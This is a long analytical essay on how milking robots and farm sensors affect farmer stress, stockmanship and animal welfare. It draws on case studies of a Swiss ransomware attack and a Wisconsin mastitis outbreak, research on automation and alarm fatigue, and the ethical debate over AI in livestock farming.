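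Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more resilient farmers tended to have herds with higher cell counts, and so probably worse udder health. Perhaps people who cope well with setbacks worry less about a high cell count, or the result may be due to chance.

Even if the link between stress and severe lameness is real, either could cause the other. An exhausted farmer may put off trimming hooves, and having several badly lame cows could make a farmer stressed. King and colleagues accept both possibilities. Their study also cannot show whether robots improve farmers' mental health, because every farm had them. The farmers had lower rates of probable anxiety (27% against 33%) and probable depression (9% against 15%) than those in a national survey, but only 34 people answered, so each difference amounts to about two people.

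The study is still a useful reminder that an alert adds work for someone who may already have too much. On a farm where one tired person handles every list and alarm, another worker may help more than a more accurate sensor.

### Does the skill of reading cows improve or fade?

Farmers call the ability to know, handle and judge animals "stockmanship". It includes spotting illness, and much of it is hard to put into words. *Is the breeder's vision threatened by precision livestock farming?*, based on a survey of dairy farmers in the French Jura that began in 2014, describes the visual part of the skill. Farmers combine many small clues about how a cow looks with what they remember of her. They do this during all their main tasks, not just when checking for disease.

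On the optimistic view, robots make farmers better at monitoring their cows, because farmers no longer have to look at udders and they get information they couldn't collect by eye. Two brothers who milked their herd with robots told Holloway and Bear that they now saw "the whole cow", where in the parlour they had seen only the small triangle around the udder. They had expected to miss problems but found the opposite. If a list showed that a cow hadn't been milked for 18 hours, they went straight to her.

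Their first point is persuasive. A person walking round the barn can see whether a cow is eating, chewing cud or standing oddly, none of which is easy to see from a milking pit. Their second point is weaker than it sounds, because the old parlour routine would have brought that cow to them well before 18 hours had passed.

The optimists can also point to farmers who have found new ways to spend time with their cows. Three of the Breton farmers with milking robots still led young cows to the machine and attached the cups by hand to get the cows used to it. When Lage and colleagues asked which skills employees needed, 78% of the farms chose being calm and respectful with cows and caring about their welfare, or being willing to change how they thought about managing them. Slightly fewer chose initiative and an interest in the software.

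The pessimistic view is that people lose a skill when they stop practising it. The best case for this comes from a farmer the researchers call David, who milks about 300 cows in a parlour on the North Yorkshire coast. He knows a cow is unwell when she comes in "out of sync", early when she usually comes late or the reverse. A slack udder confirms it, and he steers her into a pen at the end of the parlour to take her temperature. He thinks farmers with robots look at screens too much and lose this ability. Some of the Breton farmers who use the equipment fear the same about themselves.

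Such a loss is plausible because a farmer has to know how a cow looks when she is well to notice that she looks wrong. Every farmer saw hundreds of healthy cows a week during milking, and somebody who looks mainly at the cows on an alert list gets less practice at recognising normal ones. But milking didn't guarantee the skill. David himself wants each cow in and out of the parlour as fast as possible, and in the Canadian lameness survey, farmers with parlours missed about the same share of their lame cows as farmers with robots.

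That survey counts against the idea that farmers lose their skill at observing cows as soon as they install a robot. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because most farmers who had robots in 2011 and 2012 had probably learned their trade by milking cows themselves, and the large American farms had owned their robots for a median of 4.4 years. The pessimists' prediction applies most strongly to people who start on robot farms and never milk in a parlour.

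People had similar fears about the first milking machines. In a BBC discussion published in 1944, a vet called Barron warned that users of the machines might overlook mastitis unless they first drew some milk from each quarter by hand. About 90% of British herds were still milked by hand in 1939, but by 1961 about 85% were milked by machine. Parlour milking, which once looked like a threat to stockmanship, is now the tradition that David defends. One could conclude from this that farmers will adapt again, or that each generation has got used to knowing its cows a little less well.

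Some of the disagreement is about what counts as skill. Butler and Holloway (2016), in *Technology and restructuring the social field of dairy farming*, argue that robots have brought new and contested definitions of good farming. A farmer who can tell from four graphs that a cow is about to fall ill has a skill that David lacks and doesn't want, but the cow also needs somebody to notice a wound or a limp.

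The Breton interviews suggest that the effect depends on the farmer. Kling-Eveillard and colleagues sorted the farmers into three profiles, using a statistical method that groups similar answers. All seven of those who got most satisfaction from their animals said they knew them better since installing the equipment. Only four of the 13 who most valued independence, variety and the technical side of the job said the same. This comparison is rough, because six of those 13 raised broilers, and a farmer can't get to know thousands of chickens individually. The five farmers in the third group found the work unrewarding and mostly felt they had no relationship with their animals, but three of them said they knew their animals better.

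The pattern is still plausible, because a farmer who likes being among cows will probably use the time a robot frees up to watch them, while one who never enjoyed it no longer has to be there. Robots may therefore make good stockmen better while removing the minimum of contact that less interested farmers used to provide. Researchers could test this directly by showing farmers videos of sound and lame cows and comparing the scores of those who still milk, those who stopped years ago and those who never started.

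### Farmers who are missing from the studies

The people who answered are unlikely to be typical. Robot manufacturers suggested the British farmers with robots, and Lage and colleagues found farms partly through Lely and DeLaval, though companies have little reason to recommend unhappy customers. Only 27 of the 55 American farms completed the survey, and those with bad experiences may have been more or less inclined to reply.

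Satisfied robot owners may also have talked themselves into it. A robot is very expensive and often comes with a new barn, and Lage and colleagues warn that people tend to overlook the faults of costly things to justify buying them. One of the British farmers regularly showed visitors round and spoke of "selling our image". Parlour farmers also have a choice to defend. David had decided against robots, and believing that they ruin a farmer's eye helps him justify that decision.

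Farmers who have given up their robots would be especially useful to interview, because they have used both systems and no longer need to defend the purchase. None of the main British, Breton, American or Ontario studies was designed to find them. Some might have given them up because of debts or repairs, and we would learn little about cows from those cases. Others might describe missed illnesses or fading skill that current owners don't notice or don't report.

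Using robots for only part of the herd is more common in these studies. Of the large American farms, 58% still used their old parlour, and 37% had no plans to put the whole herd on robots. Fifteen farms explained why they had kept the parlour. Most were still switching to robots, and nine used the parlour to milk sick or recently calved cows. On those nine farms, people still handled the cows most likely to need attention on a daily basis, so the farmers' praise for the robots is weak evidence about relying on robots alone.

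The American survey also left out employees, as everyone who answered was an owner or a herd manager. Of these, 85% said their employees had received no training before the switch, though about a quarter would train them first if they switched again. Most thought their employees had adapted well. On a farm with hundreds of cows milked by robots, however, an employee often fetches the cows and walks past the ones without alerts. The survey did not ask employees what they see or whether anyone had taught them what to look for.

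## Investigations of farms where monitoring failed

Farmers surveyed about their milking robots mostly describe normal days, but a few published cases describe what happened when something went wrong. In the two most detailed, from Switzerland and Wisconsin, the robots kept milking, and problems arose because the farmers lacked information about individual cows.

### The Swiss ransomware case

In November 2023 Vital Bircher, who keeps more than 70 cows at Hagendorn in the Swiss canton of Zug, got a text message that his milking robot had lost its connection to the farm computer. The screen no longer showed the cows' names, weights or yields, and restarting the equipment didn't help. An IT specialist found that criminals had encrypted the data. They demanded 10,000 francs or dollars (reports differ) to unlock it, but Bircher refused to pay.

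Bircher told the farming newspaper Schweizer Bauer that the robot still read the cows' tags and milked them (Bühlmann and Haldimann, 2024, *Nur das Nötigste auf Stall-PC*). But he had lost his records. *Crooks took control of a cow milking robot* (Paganini, 2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. Experts recovered data from earlier years with an older version of the software, but the recent insemination dates were gone. Farmers use these dates to work out when each cow will calve, about nine months later, so they can watch her closely around that time. Bircher had to pay a vet about 2,000 francs because he no longer knew which cows were pregnant or for how long.

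One cow kept lying in the same stall, and one day Bircher couldn't rouse her. The vet, who found that she should have calved much earlier, removed a dead calf. They tried to save the cow but had to put her down. Bircher put the total cost of the attack at about 6,000 francs, including a new computer.

Paganini's headline, like many others, says the criminals took control of the robot, although the article explains that milking continued. NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* (2026) corrects this, stating that the attack hit the computer and the records. It draws on Paganini's article, though, so it doesn't independently confirm the rest of the story. Paganini also mentions a similar case in Hagendorn, but that is Bircher's village, so this is almost certainly the same attack counted twice.

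Bircher's quoted remarks don't explain why the calf died, but heise online's *Switzerland* says it died because the farmer couldn't get information from the robot. Calves sometimes die before birth even on farms with perfect records. If the due date had been known, somebody might have examined the cow sooner and saved her, but the calf might still have died.

Even that more modest link rests on Bircher's word, since none of these reports quotes the vet. His account is plausible. He says the cow had kept lying in one place before he realised she was ill, a warning sign that was visible without a computer. Healthy cows lie down for nearly half the day, so this is easy to overlook in a cow that nobody expects to calve. The missing date probably mattered because knowing it would have given him a reason to look at her.

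Many farms keep their records in one place. Lely's robots send their data to a central computer on the farm, which should keep working without the internet, according to the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. Lely's Swiss sales manager told Bühlmann and Haldimann that the robots milk as usual without that computer. (The reports don't give the make of Bircher's robot.) Because milking continues, a farm can lose its records while everything in the barn looks normal.

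Regular backups are a cheap remedy. Lely advises farmers to copy the data every day, alternating between two USB sticks, and to keep the copies away from the computer. Bircher now backs up to an external drive once a week and then unplugs it. A farmer who backs up weekly could still lose up to seven days of records, but that would affect only the cows inseminated in those days, and the farmer could write those few dates on a wall calendar.

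### How often such attacks happen

Bircher's case shows how losing data can harm a cow even when the robot is working, but not how often this happens. The manufacturers called the case isolated, while the Swiss Farmers' Union said there had been other attacks on milking robots but that the problem wasn't widespread.

The only figures come from a Swiss insurer, Emmental Versicherung, which had sold cyber-insurance to 101 farms over two years and received no claims. Even if all 101 farms had been insured for the full two years, an attack rate of up to about 1.5% a year would be consistent with no claims. At that rate, Denmark's roughly 700 robot farms would suffer about ten attacks a year. The policy also requires farmers to protect their computers and back up their data, so the insured farms may be safer than most.

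News reports are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Reporters covered Bircher's farm because a cow died. An attack that cost a farmer only a new computer would probably get little coverage, and a farmer whose cow died might never connect the death with a lost record.

### Two years of high cell counts in Wisconsin

*Case Study of a Mastitis Investigation in an Automatic Milking System (AMS)*, by Fuenzalida, Reinemann and McCarville, describes a Wisconsin farm with two milking robots. The farm had been treating more cows for mastitis since late 2018, and few of them recovered well. It asked the University of Wisconsin's extension service for help in late 2019, about three years after installing the robots in a new barn.

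The farmer followed up the robots' alerts, which many farmers don't do. When a cow's milk showed high conductivity, someone stripped a little milk by hand and checked for signs of clinical mastitis. If they found any, they treated her with the antibiotic ceftiofur. But this routine could not find subclinical cases, because they have no visible signs even if they trigger an alert.

A monthly cell count for each cow would have shown the problem, but the farm had no device for collecting the samples from its robots until September 2019. Once it had one, the farmer found several cows with counts of at least 200,000 whose conductivity had not been high. Fuenzalida and colleagues compared the herd with the usual targets:

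| Late 2019 | The farm | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cows with a cell count of 200,000 or more | 24% to 49% | Under 15% |
| Cows with such a count at two tests in a row | 26% | Under 5% |
| Cows with dirty udders | 17% | No more than 10% |

The tank's average cell count had already been above 200,000 every month since December 2017. In March 2019 a laboratory found *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Streptococcus agalactiae* in the tank milk. Both bacteria spread from cow to cow, mainly during milking. So for at least eight months before calling the extension service, the farm had evidence of contagious mastitis in the herd without knowing which cows had it.

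The investigators tested 34 cows, 29% of the herd, nearly all chosen for high cell counts. Every one had at least one inflamed quarter. Of the milk samples from those quarters, 37% grew *Streptococcus agalactiae*, 9% grew *Staphylococcus aureus* and 24% grew nothing. Antibiotics can work against *S. agalactiae* but, according to Fuenzalida and colleagues, not against *S. aureus*. The farm had given every visible case of mastitis the same drug and counted a cow as recovered once her milk looked normal, though she might still have been infected.

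Treating cows would not have been enough while infected and healthy cows shared milking cups. People working in a parlour can milk infected cows last, but cows in a robot herd come in any order, and disinfecting the equipment only reduces the spread. The farm therefore altered the barn to keep infected cows in a separate group.

For the robots to work efficiently, the two groups had to be about the same size. By then more than half the herd had contagious mastitis, so the farm culled many of the infected cows. That figure may come from later tests, since it could not have been established from the first 34 cows. If the farm had identified the infected cows earlier, it might have needed to cull fewer.

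The farm also fitted an automatic cell counter to each robot, which filled the most obvious gap in its monitoring. However, the British magazine Veterinary Practice warns that milk left over from one cow can give the next a false reading, so a single high count needs confirming. Fuenzalida and colleagues give no cell counts from after the changes, so it is unclear how well the changes worked.

The case shows that a farm can act on its alerts and still miss an epidemic if the alerts are based on the wrong measurement. It does not show that the robots caused the outbreak. Contagious mastitis was a problem in parlours long before robots existed, and milkers can't see subclinical cases either. Other farms may have the same problem without knowing it. This case came to light because the farmer found a sampling device and then asked for help.

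### A mastitis plan rewritten for robots

British advisers now see these problems often enough to have updated their standard method, the Mastitis Control Plan. Under this national scheme, a trained vet or adviser studies a farm's records, asks about its routines and recommends the most useful changes. Chapman (2026) reports in *3 focus areas for managing mastitis risk in robotic herds* that advisers are being called to more robot farms and that the updated plan includes questions written specifically for those farms.

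The collecting yard, where cows wait to be milked, is one of the problem areas behind the update. In a parlour herd the yard is empty for most of the day, so staff can clean it between milkings. With a robot, cows may be waiting there at any hour. If the yard is dirty, they carry the dirt into the milking box on their udders and feet.

An earlier case shows why the old questions didn't suit these farms. Farmers Weekly's *4 ways a robotic dairy got mastitis under control* describes a farm with robots where the planning software recommended squirting milk from every quarter by hand at each milking and having the milking staff look at or feel each udder. No staff were in the milking box to do either, so the advisers had to replace this advice. They also found that the farm was recording and treating clinical mastitis incorrectly and using the calving yard as a sick pen, which exposes newly calved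 cows to infection. A person walking round the farm could notice how the yard was being used, which the robot's data would not show.

Some faults are in the robots themselves. Veterinary Practice reports that teat spray often covers the teats poorly, because products differ in thickness and somebody has to adjust the nozzles to suit each one. If the cleaning solution runs out, bacteria multiply and cows develop mastitis. An empty drum beside a robot can go unnoticed until somebody checks it, whereas a milker would notice an empty spray bottle at once.

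### A power cut in New Zealand

On 23 October 2025 a windstorm cut power to about 500 farms in Southland, at the bottom of New Zealand's South Island. Kissun (2025) describes farmers scrambling for generators they had rarely needed before. One of them had gone 25 years without missing a milking because of a power cut.

Bruce Dinnington, who milks 650 cows with six robots at Dacre, already had a diesel generator in the shed, which kept his robots running during a storm. But he told Fea (2025), in *How a Dacre dairy farmer powered through a storm*, that his water ran out after 24 hours. The bore was 800 metres away, beside his old milking shed. He tried to buy water, but the carriers were already working round the clock. The report mentions no harm to his cows.

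Dinnington says that all farmers with robots have generators. That may be true locally, and they certainly need them more than most, because robots need power nearly all the time. A parlour needs it for only a few hours a day, so neighbours can take turns with a generator or even share a parlour. His farm had backup power for milking but not for the water supply, although cows need water as much as they need milking.

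*Missed milkings*, advice from New Zealand's dairy research body, DairyNZ, reports that cows in the middle of their lactation can go up to a week without milking and return to nearly full production. But a quarter of the cows left unmilked for seven days in DairyNZ's trials developed mastitis, and it expects more cases on commercial farms. It also warns that herds early in lactation are harder to manage. Most New Zealand herds calve in late winter and spring, so the October storm hit when most were early in lactation.

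### A disease that no alert was designed to find

Sensors can also detect problems their designers didn't anticipate. In early 2024, vets in Texas and nearby states saw dairy cows suddenly eat less, chew less cud and give much less milk, some of it thick and yellow. In March, laboratories identified the cause as H5N1 avian influenza, which few people had expected to find in cattle.

No farm had an alert for influenza in cows, but many had collars that measured cud-chewing and meters that measured milk yield. These devices respond to the effects of an illness whatever its cause, so they could give early warning of a new disease but could not identify it. Identifying it took vets who thought the pattern was strange and laboratories that tested for something unusual.

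The Kentucky system compared each cow with her own previous ten days, so it would flag many cows at once if a new disease spread through the herd. Software that compared each cow with the rest of the herd that day might flag hardly any, because the herd's average would fall too. A farmer who usually skips alerts would do well to treat a sudden jump in their number as a warning.

### What European law requires

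Council Directive 98/58/EC, the European Union's general law on farm animal welfare, dates from 1998, when milking robots were still rare. It did not apply to the farms in Switzerland, Wisconsin or New Zealand, but it is a useful standard for judging what went wrong on them.

The directive requires keepers to inspect animals at least once a day if their welfare depends on frequent human attention, as dairy cows' welfare clearly does. It doesn't explicitly say that a person must inspect them, but the natural reading is that somebody has to look at the cows, including those without alerts. The directive also requires enough light to inspect the animals thoroughly at any time, and collars work without light. The separate rule on checking milk expressly allows an equivalent method, whereas the inspection rule has no such clause.

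A proper daily inspection might well have helped Bircher's cow, who was visibly lying in the same place, but it would have done little for the Wisconsin herd, where most of the infected cows probably looked healthy. The directive also sets no minimum time for each cow, so a farmer who glances across a barn of 120 cows could claim to have inspected them all.

The directive requires a daily check of any automatic equipment that is essential to the animals' health and well-being. If the keeper finds a fault and can't repair it immediately, they have to protect the animals in some other way. A milking robot and a water pump surely count as essential, but it is less clear whether a computer that stores insemination dates does.

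The duty to have an alarm and a backup is much narrower. It covers only artificial ventilation, which animals in closed buildings depend on for air, and keepers must test the alarm regularly. The directive does not specifically require a generator for a milking robot or a second copy of the herd's records. Keepers must record medical treatments and deaths and keep those records for at least three years, but they do not have to record when a cow is due to calve.

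## Overseeing other automated systems that affect those who cannot report harm

Engineers automated chemical plants and airliners decades before most farmers saw a milking robot, and psychologists have long studied how supervising such machines affects people. The psychologists' findings fit robot farms fairly well, though some have hardly been tested there. Together with the dairy studies, they suggest five lessons for supervising machines that look after animals, babies or anyone else who can't report harm. The lessons hold up reasonably well in hospitals and poultry houses. They don't settle whether farms should rely on these machines, which welfare scientists and philosophers dispute.

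### What happens to people who supervise machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. These are the hardest parts of the job, and they get harder because the operator no longer gets practice from the easy work. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long spell of only watching, may keep overshooting as a novice does.

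Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm starts without that knowledge. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms. Bainbridge asked who would notice when those alarms stopped working.

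Robot farms fit this account well in one respect, because they leave people with the cows that are hardest to find. The robot can flag a cow whose milk has changed, but a person has to find one that is too ill to walk to the robot or has a wound that hasn't yet affected her yield.

There is less evidence that farmers' skills fade, but most of the farmers studied so far who use milking robots probably learned their trade by milking. Bainbridge similarly worried that automated industrial plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Any loss of skill may matter less on a farm, since a farmer who is unsure about a cow usually has time to look again or call a vet.

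Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research showing that people who are busy with other tasks tend to check a usually reliable machine too little. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't cure it. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't warn them about, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong alert without checking it.

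Staff in the smaXtec study medicated cows after about twice as many alerts as proved correct, which may be a sign of commission errors on dairy farms. But farmers seem more inclined to distrust their sensors than to trust them blindly. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, found little evidence of over-confidence. Their one possible example is a report that 15% of dairy farmers relied only on sensors to decide when to inseminate a cow.

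A farmer can distrust alerts and still be complacent. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming that all is well when it doesn't). A farmer who ignores most alerts and never walks through the barn has low compliance and high reliance. The Kentucky and Dutch studies measured only compliance, so we don't know how often farmers look at cows that haven't triggered an alert.

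Farmers also get little feedback that would teach them not to assume a cow is healthy when there is no alert. They can identify a false alert as soon as somebody checks the cow, but a mild case of mastitis that the robot missed may clear up before anyone sees it.

### When false alarms stop people responding

In laboratory experiments, most people ignored many alarms when half or fewer were correct. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was genuine, even if checking took effort, but their workload from other tasks also affected how many they ignored. Farmers can always check an alert by looking at the cow. On this evidence, lack of time may deter them more than the effort of each check, which fits the finding that Kentucky farmers checked less on days with more than 20 alerts.

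False alerts don't always lead people to neglect true ones. At air traffic control centres, 45% of the alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded because they were already watching it. False alerts may therefore do less harm on a farm where somebody looks at the cows anyway.

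Some experiments suggest that when most alarms are false, people trust not only the alarms less but also the absence of an alarm. An alert list with many false alarms could therefore lead a farmer to check the cows in person more often. Nobody seems to have tested this on a dairy farm.

### List the informal checks before removing the person

Milkers did much of their checking while doing other work, so the checks were easy to overlook when a robot took over the milking. The English farm's regular foot-bath was also easy to overlook. Before a job is automated, somebody should therefore spend several ordinary days following the people who do it and writing down everything they notice and do. Each item then needs a sensor or a named person to take it over, or a deliberate decision to drop it.

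Interviews alone will probably miss some of these checks. Werkheiser (2018), in *Precision Livestock Farming and Farmers' Duties to Livestock*, argues that people who work with animals may not know which signals they respond to, or may be embarrassed to tell an engineer that a cow looks sad. They may also have learned the skill by working beside someone more experienced, without either of them putting it into words. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it is a good reason to watch people work as well as interview them.

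Poultry houses show why the list is useful. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, explains that growing chicks give loud, high-pitched calls when they are cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when they have what they want. Anyone in the house can hear the difference, and because researchers have described it, a computer with a microphone can monitor it too. Pigs also grunt differently in good and bad situations, but the two kinds of grunt currently overlap too much to be a reliable sign. A person has to keep making any check that a sensor cannot take over.

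### Judge alerts at the real prevalence and workload

Even an accurate sensor gives mostly false alerts when a disease is rare, so buyers need to know more than its sensitivity and specificity. They should ask how many alerts to expect each day on their own farm, how many of those will be right, and how long it will take to check them all.

Sellers often have no independent tests to base an answer on. Tuyttens and colleagues report that only 14% of the sensor systems sold for assessing dairy cow welfare had been externally validated, meaning tested on animals other than those used to develop them. Without such a test, software can seem accurate for the wrong reasons. In one student exercise, a program distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

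Intensive care units have the same problem on a larger scale. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on all the monitor alarms in five adult units at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the researchers reviewed, 89% were false.

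This supports the lesson, but hospitals and farms should not necessarily set their alarms alike. An undetected abnormal heart rhythm can kill a patient within minutes, so a hospital has reason to tolerate many false alarms, whereas mild mastitis can usually wait until someone next checks the barn.

### Measure whether people act on the alerts

The four Kentucky farms used the same alert rule, but one farmer checked hardly any alerts and another checked nearly half. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the sensor's accuracy. To find out whether a monitoring system protects animals, a company or regulator has to measure how people use it.

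In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children at an American hospital and timed how quickly nurses responded to alarms. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. They responded faster when they had only one patient (3.5 minutes rather than 10.6) and more slowly as the shift went on. A hospital could use these results, which it could not get by testing the monitors alone, to change staffing or shift lengths.

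| Setting | Alerts that were correct or needed action | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Dutch robot farms | 9% were clinical mastitis | Checked 4% of alerts by the time of the visit |
| Children's hospital | Under 1% | Typically responded in about ten minutes |
| Air traffic control | 55% | Showed no sign of missing true alerts because of false ones |

The figures measure different things, but they suggest that accuracy alone doesn't determine whether people respond. The Dutch farmers' alerts were right far more often than the nurses' alarms, yet the farmers left nearly all of their alerts unchecked. This may be because nurses are on duty to respond and know that an alarm may occasionally mean a child is dying, while farmers have other work and will most likely find normal milk when they check a cow.

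Measuring responses to alerts can also go wrong. Bainbridge warned that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a farmer could likewise tick a box without looking at the cow. If inspectors judged farms by the share of alerts checked, farms could also improve their score by raising the alert threshold. It would be better to record what the person found and how long sick animals waited for treatment. Farmers may resist that too, since Tuyttens and colleagues suggest that some avoid welfare sensors for fear of exposing themselves to inspection.

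### Sample independently for harms the sensors do not measure

Farmers mostly buy sensors that help with production. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6% had automatic systems to detect when a cow is ready for insemination and 0.2% had one to detect problems with how she walks. They also warn that sensors can miss unusual problems, or common problems that an animal shows in an unusual way. Software that treats the average animal as healthy won't help if the average animal is in a bad state.

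On some Dutch dairy farms, herds avoided part of the barn for no obvious reason. The cows ate, drank and lay down less and stood more, which put them at greater risk of lameness. When researchers compared these farms with similar ones, the problem was associated with milking robots, recently built barns and investigations of stray electrical voltage. These are only correlations and the cause is unclear, but researchers could start looking for it only after someone noticed that the herds were avoiding part of the barn.

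Sensors can also cause harm that they don't record. Researchers tracked chickens with wearable tags, which at first changed the birds' behaviour and later injured them. A new design solved both problems but attracted large numbers of red mites. The tags recorded each bird's location, so somebody had to look at the birds to find the mites.

Poultry farms especially need this kind of inspection because they usually monitor whole flocks. According to Dawkins, a farm with ten houses may produce 3 million broilers (chickens reared for meat) a year, so a problem that affects 1% of them harms 30,000 birds. An inspector would need to examine about 300 birds at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected bird, since the chance that all 300 are unaffected is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Examining that many is feasible, but it works only if the inspector can recognise the problem and doesn't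 examine only the birds that are easiest to catch.

Cameras can identify flocks with a lot of lameness from their movements before a person can. Dawkins (2024), in *Active walking in broiler chickens*, proposes starting automated welfare assessment with sustained, sound walking, which is widely accepted as a sign of health and which existing technology can recognise. That seems sensible, but a bird can walk well and still be afraid of people or have sore skin, so inspectors should spend their limited time on problems the camera doesn't detect.

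A farm could start from the European Commission's welfare indicators, which include lameness, illness, injuries, deaths, abnormal behaviour and interactions with people. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* compares them with what researchers have measured using sensors in 100 studies. The farm could mark the indicators its own sensors cover and have an outsider assess the rest.

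### Keep a way of caring that works when the data are gone

When the Swiss farmer lost his insemination dates, the robot kept milking, so there was little sign in the barn that anything was wrong. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, and therefore wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A robot that has lost its records could, for example, print a list of the cows with missing dates. Better still, the farm could keep the most important dates on paper.

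Farms outside Switzerland are also at risk. Tuyttens and colleagues cite Danish research by Andrade and Anneberg (2014) that found technology breakdown to be a risk factor for animal neglect on pig and cattle farms. Large, highly automated farms with few staff are probably the most exposed, because they have the fewest people to take over when the technology fails.

Hospitals have more staff and more practice with emergencies than dairy farms, but losing data still harms their patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with others and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate is statistical, and the deaths were not individually confirmed, but it suggests that a written backup plan is not enough if nobody has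 practised it.

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills would help here too. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. A farmer could switch off the screen once a month and look at every cow with only a paper list. At a minute per cow, a herd of 120 would take two hours. The exercise would show whether the paper records were usable and give new workers practice in recognising a healthy cow. Nobody has tested whether it would make farmers better at spotting illness, but it takes little enough time to be worth trying.

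### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Neither a baby in intensive care nor a cow can report harm, but other people can report it for the baby. At the children's hospital, nurses took about 12 minutes to respond when relatives were at the bedside and about 6 when they weren't. Perhaps the nurses trusted the relatives to call if something was wrong. A cow has no one at her side to do this, and if the farmer doesn't notice that she is ill, there may be no one else on the farm who will.

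Patients also have legal rights, and an unexpected death can lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit. A farmer has to record a cow's death but will rarely have to explain it. Hospitals can assign one nurse to one or two very ill patients, which no dairy farm could afford. And unlike a doctor, a farmer may decide that a sick cow isn't worth treating and send her to slaughter.

For these reasons, farms will probably find it harder than hospitals to act on the lessons. Listing informal checks and keeping paper records cost little anywhere, but responding faster often takes more staff, which hospitals have much stronger reasons to pay for. Poultry farms are in a worse position than dairy farms, because a chicken is worth so little that a farmer will seldom treat her individually, even if a sensor could find her.

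### The dispute over livestock sensors and AI

Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, is cautiously optimistic about farm technology. By her definition, an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Computers can already help with health, and they could learn what animals want by recording where they go and what they will work for. Dairy cows, for instance, will push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* adds that sensors can assess animals without the stress of disturbing or handling them.

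Dawkins (2025), in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is optimistic, but on three conditions. The public and the industry must accept that the automated measures capture good welfare, there must be scientific evidence of benefits on commercial farms, and the industry must see that welfare pays. The third condition is the most awkward because relieving a cow's pain doesn't always pay.

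Tuyttens and colleagues accept that sensors could help, but they think enthusiasm has outpaced the evidence. Of the twelve threats they list, the most relevant here is that farmers will use the time they save to keep more animals. The New York dairy in the Cornell trial said its sensors might let it add 300 cows, which suggests that this worry is justified. Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World*, see a related risk that health and productivity will come to define welfare because sensors measure those.

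More recent work suggests that developers have done little to address these concerns. *AI for One Welfare* (Foris, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that animal welfare scientists have rarely taken part in developing AI tools for assessing welfare. *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming* (Baxter, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) warns that badly designed wearable sensors can injure animals or change how they and their companions behave. Vets may also lose influence. *Vets at risk of being bypassed by AI use on farms* (Simpson, 2025) reports on a discussion, whose speakers included the philosopher Jonathan Birch, where farm vets heard that they were at a "fork in the road" in shaping how farms use AI.

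*You're opening Pandora's Box* reports group discussions in Australia about fully automated poultry farms. Participants broadly accepted the idea on condition that the birds' welfare came first, and some thought that removing people could prevent cruelty. That is plausible for the worst farms. On the Hungarian farm where the milker sometimes hit the cows, signs of stress fell after a robot took over. But a robot may fail to detect that an animal is ill.

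The philosopher Werkheiser objects on different grounds. He argues that people have special duties to animals they have bred to depend on them, much as parents have duties to their children. Parents can't discharge all of those duties by installing sensors and automatic controls, and perhaps farmers can't either. On this view, a farmer who relies entirely on machines to detect problems fails in a duty, even if the machines detect more than the farmer would. The farmer may still use sensors as an aid, as a parent may use a baby monitor.

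The analogy is stronger for neglect than for the relationship itself. Children need their parents' attention for its own sake, but a dairy cow may get little from the farmer's company, and she would presumably rather have her mastitis treated a day earlier than have a person spot it. Werkheiser (2020), in *Technology and responsibility*, also accepts that robots could benefit cows in ways other than health, citing the argument that milking robots give cows more autonomy by letting them choose when to be milked, though one-way gates and pellets limit that choice.

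The most radical objection is that better monitoring could increase suffering overall. *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, by the philosopher Peter Singer and his colleague Yip Fai Tse, makes the general case for considering animals. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Tse and Singer (2023) apply that case to intensive farms. AI that controls disease lets farmers keep animals more densely, which makes food cheaper. People then buy more of it, so farmers keep more animals. Tse and Singer conclude that AI should instead help to develop alternatives to animal products.

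Tse and Singer think total suffering is likely to rise, but whether they are right depends on how much better each animal's life becomes and how many more animals farmers keep. If the number of animals rose by 10%, suffering per animal would have to fall by more than 9% for the total to fall. Nobody has measured either change for milking robots. The argument applies to anything that makes animal farming cheaper, so it doesn't help a farmer who already has a robot decide how to supervise it.

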